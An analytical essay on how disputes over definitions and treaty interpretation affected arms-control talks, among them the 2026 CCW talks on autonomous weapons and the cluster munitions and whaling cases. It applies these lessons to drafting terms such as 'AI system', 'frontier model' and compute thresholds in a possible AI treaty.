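States that want a definition usually draft one or propose changes that others might accept, so a state that only criticizes other states' drafts may be stalling. However, a small delegation may lack the lawyers and engineers to write its own.

A definition that covers nothing in existence is also suspicious, because whoever proposes it gives up nothing under the ban. But it may be an honest attempt to stop a weapon before it comes into use. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers were in regular use.

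Refusing even a working definition, which the parties could revise later, is a stronger sign that a government is trying to delay. But temporary wording tends to stay because later negotiators start from it, so a cautious government may have a legitimate reason to refuse.

Perhaps the best evidence comes after a state gets the definition it asked for. If it promptly finds another reason not to begin, the definition was probably not its main concern. Outsiders can still rarely prove a motive, because a government's lawyers may sincerely doubt a text that its generals want to block for other reasons, and the same speech can serve both groups.

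### Rival definitions of an autonomous weapon

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with a separate protocol for each type. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 and had reached no substantive outcome by May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly blocking talks on one.

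For much of that time, governments meant different things by the term. American policy since 2012 has called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. British military doctrine of 2011 required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction", which no weapon could do. Russia argued in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion. But under the American definition, the guns that navies had used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically were working examples.

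In April 2018 China proposed five basic characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to terminate the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations

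If a weapon must have all five, hardly any army would want one, because the army could not switch it off or rely on it to spare friendly troops. The table compares this list with the American definition and the description that the parties' expert group adopted in 2026.

| Weapon | American policy | China's five characteristics | Expert group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose remote pilot chooses and fires at each target | No | No | No |
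| Missile that a soldier locks on to one tank | No | No | No |
| Drone that searches an area for hours and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles | Yes | No | Probably |
| Unstoppable machine that kills at random and teaches itself new abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China said in the same month that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. If the ban had used China's own list as its definition, it would not have covered any existing weapons, which looks like stalling. However, in 2022 China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and proposed to regulate the rest. That suggests another reading, in which China used the list to specify which weapons it would agree to ban, rather than to define autonomy, and included none that it might want.

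### The 2026 characterisation

From 2024 the expert group worked on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), one version of the draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a human set the parameters of the target.

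The word "lethal" was hard to define because the same weapon can kill a soldier or destroy an empty truck. In September 2025 the chair tried defining it as the capacity to cause death, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The compromise kept "lethal" in the name and added that a system is not excluded from the characterisation just because someone can use it without killing anyone.

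Delegates argued over the text again in the group's last week, according to an automatic, unofficial transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). South Korea wanted to add a reference to lethal force to the opening sentence, but Ireland replied that this would upset the compromise. A larger dispute concerned an exclusion for weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets". Ireland and others feared a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon is in the field. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to choose each target.

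Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair read out how it should be understood, according to another United Nations transcript. The excluded group must be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. The exclusion applies if an officer sends drones against one column of trucks that she has identified, but not if she tells them to find trucks anywhere in the district. The chair also said that the test is what a system is capable of, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on the system's designed purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not exempt a system by calling its autonomous mode a backup.

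The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the draft characterisation "workable and principled". But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the report's duties, and that the text lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability. Some governments may have found the broad characterisation easier to accept because the duties attached to it were weaker.

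### The Review Conference of November 2026

With a characterisation agreed, the parties had to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty. They had stated their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. The table combines those statements with reports from the following two months.

| State or group | The characterisation | A binding treaty |
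|---|---|---|
| United States | Suggested wording, and welcomed agreement on something that "has long eluded us" | Prefers a non-binding text |
| Russia | Joined the consensus | Sees no convincing argument for new restrictions |
| China | Joined the consensus | Abstained in a UN vote in October; campaigners counted it as a supporter in November |
| India | Called the agreed elements a strong foundation | Wants more deliberation; campaigners found its November position unclear |
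| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Joined the consensus, some with concerns about the exclusion | Proposed formal negotiations |

The seven states in the last row submitted their proposal before the conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The October vote, in the General Assembly's First Committee, was on a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports 163 votes in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstentions. It also quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A month later, China was on a list of 98 treaty supporters compiled by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, according to dnoticias.pt's *Portugal e mais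 97 países apoiam tratado que limite armas autónomas* (2026).

Counts of supporters have varied widely, partly because they measure different things. The earliest count here is from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 40 | New law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch |
| May 2025 | More than 120 | Calls to negotiate a treaty | Human Rights Watch |
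| September 2025 | 42 | Starting negotiations from the chair's draft | Reaching Critical Will |
| September 2026 | 76, of which 70 are parties to the CCW | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| October 2026 | 163 | The UN resolution | The Straits Times |
| November 2026 | 98 | A treaty, in statements at the conference | dnoticias.pt |

Some of the classifications are doubtful. Stop Killer Robots counted France as a supporter, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian, lists it among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Both descriptions are understandable, because France had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would work with others on any mandate that could win consensus. In any case, seventy parties are a majority of the CCW, but even 127 would not be enough under its consensus rule.

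The conference opened on 16 November and stopped almost at once, because Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate. Much of the week's work then took place in private. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes a draft, seen by the news agency AFP, that would have launched negotiations towards a framework protocol, mainly to set out how existing humanitarian law applies.

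Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" and the final text does not mention negotiations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Antena 3 gives the verb as "elaborate", by consensus. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this and must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, the Turkish news site Anews explains. The new mandate at least refers to an instrument, whereas the 2021 conference asked experts to "elaborate" only "possible measures". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports.

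### Reading the signs

The United States has slowed the process, but not by stalling over a definition. It has had its own definition, which covers existing weapons, since 2012, and it proposed wording and accepted the resulting characterisation. In September it asked for a multi-year mandate and more work on how existing law applies. In November, according to RBC-Ukraine, it proposed five years to agree on a mandate. India also accepted the characterisation and asked for more time.

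Russia is a better example of a state using disputes over definitions to delay. It once said that the lack of working examples was the main obstacle, then joined a consensus on what the weapons are, and then held up the conference over who could attend. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith, while the American delegates had tried to find consensus. But Russia has also said for years that existing law is enough. If it believes this, a better definition would never have changed its vote, and its objections about definitions may have been sincere but secondary.

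The quieter opponents are harder to assess. One diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a treaty can let another government block it and keep its own reputation for flexibility.

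### The comprehensive convention on terrorism

A dispute over a definition can also block a treaty when every side has offered text. Since 2000, a United Nations committee and its successor have worked on a comprehensive convention against terrorism, starting from an Indian draft. States broadly agree on the core offence, which is unlawfully and intentionally causing death, serious injury or serious damage to property in order to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to act. They disagree about who is exempt, and the main rival texts date from 2002.

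| Exempt conduct | Coordinator's text | Organisation of Islamic Cooperation's text |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting in an armed conflict | Activities of "armed forces" | Activities of "the parties", including under foreign occupation |
| Other official duties of a state's military | Exempt if other international law governs them | Exempt only if they conform to international law |

If an armed group fighting an occupying army bombed one of its barracks, the Islamic states' text would more clearly leave the attack to the law of armed conflict, while the coordinator's text might let the occupying state prosecute it as terrorism. The Islamic states' text would also expose soldiers to terrorism charges if they broke international law on official duty. The disagreement over wording stems from disputes over Palestine and Kashmir that a drafting committee cannot settle. By the signs above, the disagreement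 is honest, since both sides propose text and both texts cover real attacks, but it has delayed the convention as long as a deliberate tactic could have.

States have found it easier to agree on treaties about particular acts than on a comprehensive convention. They adopted conventions on terrorist bombings in 1997 and on financing terrorism in 1999, before work on the comprehensive convention began, and one on nuclear terrorism in 2005, while that work was stalled. The bombing and nuclear conventions contain the "armed forces" exemption that the Islamic states reject in the comprehensive text. Those states could accept the exemption more easily in a treaty covering only one kind of attack. However, when Pakistan joined the bombing convention, it declared that the convention did not apply to struggles for self-determination, and several governments objected.

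An AI treaty could similarly forbid specific acts, such as giving an AI system control over the launch of nuclear weapons, without defining "frontier model". But such a treaty would not cover dangers left off its list.

### Ways around the dispute

**Working characterisations.** Delegates to the autonomous weapons talks got past the dispute over a definition by making it provisional. Ireland had told the group that seeking a "watertight" version before negotiations was "futile". The delegates then agreed on a description for the first time in twelve years of talks. But because the text is without prejudice, it settles very little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph was merely descriptive, and added that the group's work should not be the basis for a binding instrument. Any party can reopen the wording in 2027.

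**Agreeing on the prohibitions first.** On 3 September the chair asked delegates to set aside the characterisation of autonomous weapons while they went through most of the other paragraphs, according to a United Nations transcript. This kept the talks moving, but the prohibitions that survived mostly restate existing law. The ICRC did not get the ban it wanted on autonomous weapons that target people. The method worked much better for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo committed to banning those that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without settling which ones did, and they had a treaty fifteen months later. However, all of them wanted a ban, while some parties to the CCW did not.

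**Defining by exclusion.** The draft that states took to the final cluster munitions conference, in Dublin, left a blank in the definition for any further exceptions. Article 2 of the finished Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) starts broadly, with any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then excludes munitions for smoke, flares, air defence or electronic effects, and any munition that meets all of these criteria:

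- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

The ban does not cover Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two sensor-guided submunitions, but it does cover the American CBU-105 bomb, which releases 40 guided warheads, despite the bomb's sensors and self-destruction devices. This method makes states argue for any exception they want, because a weapon they cannot get excluded stays banned. A weapon must meet every item on the list to be allowed, whereas under China's list of five characteristics it had to meet every item to be banned.

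An AI treaty could cover every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, unless the model works only in a field listed as harmless, was not trained on a covered model's outputs, and has passed dangerous-capability tests by two independent teams. System A, the benefits calculator, would not be covered because it has no training compute. B would be covered because biological design would not be a listed field, and D because it was trained on C's outputs. C and E would be covered because they are general-purpose models. These exceptions would be harder to verify than a count of submunitions, which an inspector can make by opening a shell, because most of the evidence would come from the developer. Hundreds of harmless models would also need an exemption.

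The cluster munitions treaty and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines were both negotiated outside the consensus forum. After November's result, some observers and former military officials suggested doing the same for autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. The General Assembly is another possibility, since it can decide by vote and 163 states have supported negotiations there.

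### A clear treaty without the main powers

Several governments want to keep the talks in the CCW. India values the forum because it brings the major military powers together with a wider membership, and South Korea argued in September that rules can be practical and effective only with "all major states". South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

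The cluster munitions convention supports their concern. It has more than 100 parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine have not joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States sent Ukraine large numbers from 2023. The convention defines the weapons precisely, but that did not help Lithuania, which left in March 2025, citing the threat from neighbouring Russia.

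The convention has still had some effect. Its parties destroyed their declared stocks, nearly 180 million submunitions, and the American company Textron stopped making the CBU-105 in 2016, partly because foreign demand had fallen. The CCW, which works by consensus, did no better. In 2011 it considered a protocol banning cluster munitions made before 1980, which American officials said would have removed more than two million American munitions from use. About fifty states rejected it because it would have legitimised the newer ones. The parties had to choose between a clear ban that the largest military powers would ignore and a weaker one that would have bound some of them, and they ended up with only the clear ban.

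Leaving out the main powers would weaken a treaty on frontier AI more than it weakened the one on cluster munitions. Many countries had cluster munitions to destroy, but the leading AI models come from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. A treaty without those two countries could cover almost no frontier models, however well it defined them. It might still matter if its members included the states that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines, because those states could use its definition in their export conditions.

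## How the meaning of a treaty term can change over time

A treaty on AI might stay in force for decades while the technology and its vocabulary change. If states signed one in 2027, a reader in 2047 would have to decide whether "AI system" meant what the negotiators understood by it or what people now understood by it.

The stricter approach is to read a term as the parties understood it when they concluded the treaty, on the ground that they consented only to the duties that followed from that meaning. Evolutionary interpretation gives the term the meaning it has when someone applies it. International courts defend this approach by appealing to consent as well, arguing that the parties chose a word whose meaning they expected to change. The two approaches therefore differ mostly over what the parties intended.

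### Three cases at the International Court of Justice

The Covenant of the League of Nations, drafted in 1919, placed certain former colonies under the administration of other states as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa, which administered South West Africa (now Namibia), later argued that some of the negotiators had regarded such mandates as close to annexation. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Namibia (S.W. Africa)* (1971) rejects that argument. The judges accepted that they had to start from the parties' intentions in 1919, but they considered concepts such as the "well-being and development" of peoples to be "by definition evolutionary", so the parties must have accepted them as such. By 1971, only two of the fifteen other mandated territories were still under United Nations supervision. The judges concluded that the ultimate aim of the trust was self-determination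 and independence.

In the *Aegean Sea* case, the meaning of a term expanded to the disadvantage of the state that had chosen it. Greece wanted a ruling against Turkey on rights to the continental shelf, the seabed off its coasts, and relied on a 1928 treaty for settling disputes. When Greece joined that treaty in 1931, it had excluded disputes about its "territorial status". It now argued that the exclusion covered only attempts to revise the borders drawn after the First World War, since the legal idea of a continental shelf was unknown in 1928. The International Court of Justice (1978) held that "territorial status" was a generic term, presumably meant to follow the law as it developed, and that it therefore included the shelf. Greece's own case also depended on the word "rights" in the same treaty having expanded to include the shelf, and the court saw no reason to treat the two terms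 differently. Because the exclusion applied, the court found that it had no jurisdiction.

The judges distinguished their case from that of a 1939 oil concession, which an arbitrator had read as excluding the continental shelf. They reasoned that someone who transfers valuable property presumably means to transfer only the rights he has at the time.

The International Court of Justice gave the fullest statement of the rule in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), a dispute over tourist boats. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua read this as "with articles of trade", which would have limited the right to carrying goods. The Court adopted Costa Rica's reading, "for the purposes of commerce", mainly because the rest of the sentence makes no sense under Nicaragua's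 reading.

Nicaragua replied that "commerce" meant only trade in goods in 1858. It said boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a good profit, but nobody called that commerce, and there were no tourists. The judges held that parties who use a generic term must know that its meaning is likely to change. If they also made the treaty for a very long or unlimited period, a reader should presume, as a general rule, that they meant the term to evolve. "Comercio" refers to a whole class of activity, and the treaty was meant to settle a border permanently, so the present meaning applied. Costa Rican operators could therefore carry tourists who paid more than a token price.

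The judges did not accept every modern meaning of "commerce". They rejected Costa Rica's argument that it included nearly all contact between people, such as visits by officials providing health care, because the words "for the purposes of commerce" would then have excluded almost nothing. They held that the right did not cover police boats either. They also rejected Nicaragua's argument that a limit on sovereignty should be read narrowly. Governments would probably make the same argument about a limit on AI training.

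*Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, summarises the result as making the word's 2009 meaning control, regardless of what the parties meant by it in 1858. This describes the outcome fairly, but the rule rests on a presumption about what the parties intended, so evidence of a different intention could defeat it. The Court has also kept to original meanings, which are better suited to technical phrases that fix a boundary. In 1999, for example, it gave "centre of the main channel" in an Anglo-German agreement of 1890 the meaning the phrase had in 1890.

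### Turtles and music downloads

Trade tribunals have used similar reasoning on terms that technology or science had made outdated. In *United States – Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles. The United States relied on an exception for conserving "exhaustible natural resources", which negotiators had written in 1947. Some of the countries challenging the ban argued that the exception covered resources like minerals, not animals, because animals reproduce. The Appellate Body described the term as "by definition, evolutionary", a phrase from the Namibia opinion, and held that living species could be exhaustible. It cited the commitment to sustainable development in the preamble to the WTO's 1994 founding agreement, and a treaty that listed the turtles as threatened with extinction. The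 United States won on the meaning of the term but lost the case because it had applied the ban in a discriminatory way.

The second dispute is closer to AI because it was about a new technology. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to let foreign companies take part in "sound recording distribution services". China argued that this covered only physical products such as CDs. The United States argued that it covered recorded sound "whether as a physical or non-physical product", according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009). In the WTO's *China* (2009), the Appellate Body sided with the United States, finding the words "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time", in an agreement of indefinite duration. It added that if the date of each promise fixed its meaning, two states could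 have different duties under identical words because they had joined in different years. An AI treaty that states joined over twenty years would have the same problem if its terms were read that way.

### What the parties agree or do later

Evolutionary interpretation looks back to what the parties intended at the start. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention provides another route, through what they do afterwards. A reader must take into account:

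- any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application
- any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement about its interpretation
- any relevant rules of international law that apply between them

Later practice can change the meaning of a term even if the term is not generic. According to the 2009 judgment, that practice can depart from the original intent if it amounts to a tacit agreement. Judge Leonid Skotnikov would have decided the river case on that basis, because Nicaragua had allowed Costa Rican tourist boats on the river for years.

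The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) sets out how to use such evidence. Several of its thirteen conclusions would matter for AI:

- The parties need a common understanding that they are aware of and accept. It does not have to be legally binding.
- A state's silence can count as acceptance, but only if the circumstances called for a reaction.
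- What companies do is not practice under the treaty, though it may help in assessing what states do.
- A decision by a conference of the parties counts as a later agreement only if it expresses agreement in substance, however the conference adopted it.
- Later practice can help show whether the parties meant a term to evolve in the first place.
- A reader presumes that the parties are interpreting the treaty and not amending it.

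Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and all the parties then openly allowed runs of 3×10^25 for several years. They could not defend this as a reinterpretation of the limit, because 10^25 cannot be read as 3×10^25. They would have to argue that their practice had amended the treaty, and the International Law Commission notes that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone. If the parties wanted a higher limit, they would be safer adopting one formally.

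Even if every leading laboratory called its models "superintelligent", that would not count as practice under the treaty. A government that used the word the same way in its treaty reports would contribute to practice, but the term would take on that meaning only if the other parties accepted it.

### Resolutions that Japan did not support

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", a term it does not define. In 2010 Australia sued Japan over a programme that killed whales in the Antarctic under such permits. Australia argued that the convention allowed killing only when researchers had no other method. It cited resolutions and guidelines of the International Whaling Commission, where all the parties sit, as later agreement and practice under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

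In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice declined to treat the International Whaling Commission's resolutions as evidence of the parties' agreement on what the whaling convention meant. The Commission had adopted many of them without the support of all the parties, including Japan. These included a 1995 resolution that would have allowed killing whales for research only in "exceptional circumstances". In the weaker documents it approved by consensus, the Commission asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods would work, but did not forbid killing where such methods existed.

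The Court held that resolutions adopted by consensus or unanimously may be relevant to interpretation, and that Japan had to give due regard to recommendations about other methods. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* went further, treating the resolutions of a body that includes every member state as part of the parties' later practice, and so as a possible aid to interpretation. A majority of AI treaty members could therefore put pressure on a dissenting state by passing resolutions on what "frontier model" means, but they could not make their definition the treaty's.

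Australia's four criteria for scientific research came largely from a scientist it had called as a witness. The judges thought the criteria described well-conceived research but did not interpret the term in the treaty. Similarly, a panel of computer scientists might agree on a good definition of AGI without establishing what the term meant in a treaty, unless the parties had given the panel that power.

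Japan still lost the case, because the judges held that its permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The programme's design was not reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and the judges applied an objective test rather than relying on Japan's own perception. A state that exempted a huge training run as "safety research" could face the same kind of test if a court had jurisdiction.

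### Applying the test to AI terms

The table assumes a treaty of unlimited duration that does not specify whether its terms can evolve.

| Term in the treaty | Is it generic? | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| "AI system", undefined | Yes | It may come to cover new kinds of AI, or lose familiar ones |
| "AI system", with the OECD's 2023 wording copied in | Yes, though the definition limits it | "Infers" and "content" may come to cover new techniques, but later OECD revisions do not enter automatically |
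| "10^25 FLOP" of training compute | The number is not, but "training" is | Which operations count towards the number |
| "Frontier model", compared with the best models of the day | Yes | Which models qualify, even if the meaning stays the same |
| "Superintelligence", undefined | Yes | Possibly everything, as the official American usage shows |

"AI system" is much like "comercio", because it refers to a broad class of things that the negotiators knew would change. If engineers replaced neural networks with another learning method in 2035, a tribunal applying the 2009 test would probably count the result as AI. The term's meaning could also narrow to exclude technologies that people no longer think of as AI, such as optical character recognition.

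Later interpretation cannot change the number in a compute threshold, even if it becomes outdated, but it could change what counts toward that number. The parties may have written "10^25 FLOP of training" when they thought of training as pre-training, and a later reader could include reinforcement learning or the generation of synthetic data. A model below the threshold on the first reading could exceed it on the second. A reader could hardly stretch the "floating-point" in FLOP to cover integer arithmetic, because the phrase names a particular kind of arithmetic.

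The range of models covered by "frontier model" changes for a different reason. Under the relative definition, new releases change which models qualify but not what the term means, just as "the tallest building in the world" refers to different buildings at different times. Courts therefore do not have to update the term's meaning with each release. Evolutionary interpretation would matter only if the comparison itself changed, for instance if people began to use "frontier" for any dangerous model.

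The test is less useful for "superintelligence". It shows when a term's meaning can change, but it does little to help choose between rival modern meanings, such as the official American one and the one researchers use.

### System E and "models trained after entry into force"

Suppose a treaty of unlimited duration enters into force in January 2028 and requires states to report "models trained after entry into force". The developer of System E finished pre-training in 2027, then spent two years on post-training, which made the model far more capable. In 2030, another party learns of System E and complains that the developer's government never reported it.

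E's government would say that "trained" means pre-trained, so E is an old model. Even a reader who looked only for the original meaning would need to know when the treaty was negotiated. In early 2024, fine-tuning usually took so little compute that negotiators might well have ignored it. By 2027, they would have known that post-training could transform a model, and the ordinary meaning of "trained" would probably have already included post-training.

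The 2009 test strengthens the complaint. Training is a class of activity, like commerce, and the treaty has no end date, so "trained" should have its 2030 meaning. Applying the duty to E would not be retroactive, because the post-training took place after the treaty entered into force.

The rest of the phrase gives E's government a better argument. The date is not a generic term, and the parties evidently included it to exclude existing models. If any later training made an old model count as new, a hospital that spent an afternoon adjusting a 2026 model to its own records would also have "trained" a model after entry into force. A sensible reading would cover E but not the hospital, but the treaty has no threshold to separate them. A tribunal could not add a numerical one, even if it could read "trained" broadly.

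The parties' later practice might resolve the question. If every party, including E's government, had been reporting heavily post-trained versions of old models since 2028, that would be good evidence of a shared reading. If E's government had left such models out of its reports without telling the others, it could not treat their silence as agreement, because they could not object to something they did not know about.

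The drafters could have avoided most of this by covering "any model on which more than 10^24 FLOP of training, of any kind, takes place after entry into force, including further training of an earlier model". This wording would cover E if its post-training was large enough, and it would exclude the hospital. The figure is only an illustration and, like any other threshold, would become outdated.

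### Whether evolution can keep an AI treaty current

Evolutionary interpretation is attractive because it avoids the need to amend a treaty. Amendment usually requires new negotiations and ratifications, which a state that benefits from the old text can stall. If the meaning of general terms changes with the technology, the existing text can cover systems that nobody had imagined when the parties signed it. This argument depends on three premises, each of which is doubtful for AI.

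The first is that a tribunal or an agreed body exists to decide how a term's meaning has changed. All the cases above had one, but neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. Without a tribunal, a government can use the argument to escape a duty as easily as to extend one, as the 1985 American reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty illustrates.

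Evolutionary readings also need the parties' acceptance to work in practice. South Africa rejected the 1971 opinion, and Namibia became independent only in 1990. Japan stopped the Antarctic programme after the whaling judgment, but in 2015 it excluded disputes about marine living resources from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2019 it left the convention. The United States benefited from evolutionary readings in both trade disputes, but later accused the Appellate Body of creating obligations that members had never accepted. It blocked the appointment of new members until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear an appeal.

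Finally, the body has to act in time. Costa Rica sued in September 2005, after the two states failed to settle within an agreed three years, and won in July 2009. The court proceedings alone lasted longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. That delay is tolerable in a dispute over tourist boats, but a ruling on whether a treaty covers a new kind of model may come too late to matter.

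A technical body that meets regularly could work faster, and the whaling convention shows one way to give it authority. The convention's detailed rules are in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-fourths majority. A government that objects in time is not bound by the amendment until it withdraws its objection. The Court called the convention "an evolving instrument" because of the Commission's functions. For AI, the right to object would be a serious weakness, because the government with the leading laboratory would be the most likely to use it. But governments sometimes withdraw their objections. Japan objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and withdrew its objection in 1986. According to Australia, it did so under the threat of American trade sanctions.

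### Saying in the text whether a term can evolve

A government may refuse to sign a treaty if the meaning of its terms could later expand to impose obligations the government did not expect. Nicaragua could not have foreseen that its 1858 treaty with Costa Rica would give Costa Rica a right to run tourist trips. A state that promised in 2027 to let inspectors examine its "AI systems" might find by 2047 that the term covered systems in its hospitals, power stations and weapons. This risk is greatest for the states with the most advanced AI, whose participation in a treaty is also the most important.

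The reply is that the parties can specify how each term should behave. For example:

| Aim | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Freeze the meaning | "as the parties understood the term on the date of signature, as recorded in Annex A" |
| Let the meaning evolve | "as the term is generally understood when a party applies this article" |
| Follow an outside text | "as defined by the OECD, including any later revision" |
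| Let a body decide | "as the technical body determines, by a three-fourths majority" |

An express clause of this kind would override the presumption, which exists only to establish what the parties intended. Freezing the term's meaning would reassure a cautious state, but the negotiators would have to record their shared understanding in enough detail for someone to use it twenty years later. Following an outside text gives power over the definition to whoever writes that text. China, for example, is not a member of the OECD and would have little reason to accept its future definitions.

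States may not agree on which terms should evolve, and may leave the matter out of the treaty. If the treaty uses generic terms and has no end date, the meanings of those terms are then presumed to evolve. A state that wants fixed meanings therefore has more reason to insist on a clause that fixes them. It could also ask for a short treaty. The presumption is much weaker for a treaty that expires after five years, and the parties could revise the definitions each time they renewed it.

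Drafters could also decide whether a term's meaning can change based on the duty it applies to. The meaning of "AI system" might evolve in an article that requires reports of serious accidents, where a broader meaning adds some paperwork, but stay fixed in an article that allows sanctions or bans a kind of model. A government worried about the ban would then have less reason to resist a reporting duty that expands over time.

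## Safety, security and other words that differ between languages

If a treaty has texts in two languages, a term can also have two meanings from the day states sign it. In English, "safety" usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, while "security" concerns attack and theft. The Chinese *anquan*, the Russian *bezopasnost*, the Spanish *seguridad* and the German *Sicherheit* can each mean both. A treaty that included the United States and China would almost certainly have English and Chinese texts, and a duty about "AI safety" could be wider in the Chinese text than in the English one.

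Chinese officials translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security" depending on the subject. The word is in the Chinese names of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Work Safety Law. For AI they usually choose "safety". In September 2024 a national standards committee published an "AI Safety Governance Framework" in Chinese and English. The framework lists the theft of a model's parameters as a safety risk, though most English-speaking engineers would call it a security problem.

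English speakers sometimes use the difference between "safety" and "security" to signal a change of priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute kept studying how people might lose control of advanced AI, which is a safety question in the usual English sense. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a translation that used it in both names would not show the change.

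### How nuclear institutions separate the two

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "nuclear safety" to mean preventing accidents and limiting their effects, and "nuclear security" to mean preventing theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Languages with one everyday word for both need an extra word or a special term to distinguish them.

| Language | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security |
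|---|---|---|
| French | *sûreté* | *sécurité* |
| Spanish | *seguridad tecnológica* (technological) | *seguridad física* (physical) |
| Russian | *yadernaya bezopasnost* | *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost* (physical) |
| Chinese | *he anquan* | *he anbao* |
| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherung* |

These pairs work among specialists, but governments do not always keep to them. China's government used *he anquan*, the term for nuclear safety, in its name for the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016.

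French has two everyday nouns for safety and security, but their meanings depend on the sector. In aviation and shipping, *sécurité* is protection against accidents and *sûreté* is protection against attack, the reverse of the IAEA's usage. French nuclear law adds a third pattern, in which *sécurité nucléaire* includes *sûreté nucléaire* along with radiation protection and defence against malicious acts. The UN General Assembly's *Sûreté et sécurité du personnel humanitaire*, on aid workers, puts the nouns in the same order as the English "safety and security". A French drafter of an AI treaty could therefore get opposite advice from nuclear and aviation specialists on which noun to use.

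The nuclear treaties on reporting depend less on the words "safety" and "security". They use terms such as "accident" and "theft", which are much easier to translate. A 1986 convention requires a state to notify others of an accident that could spread significant radioactive material across a border. A 1980 convention on physical protection requires a state to inform the states concerned of any "theft, robbery or other unlawful taking" of nuclear material.

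### Resolution 78/265 in five languages

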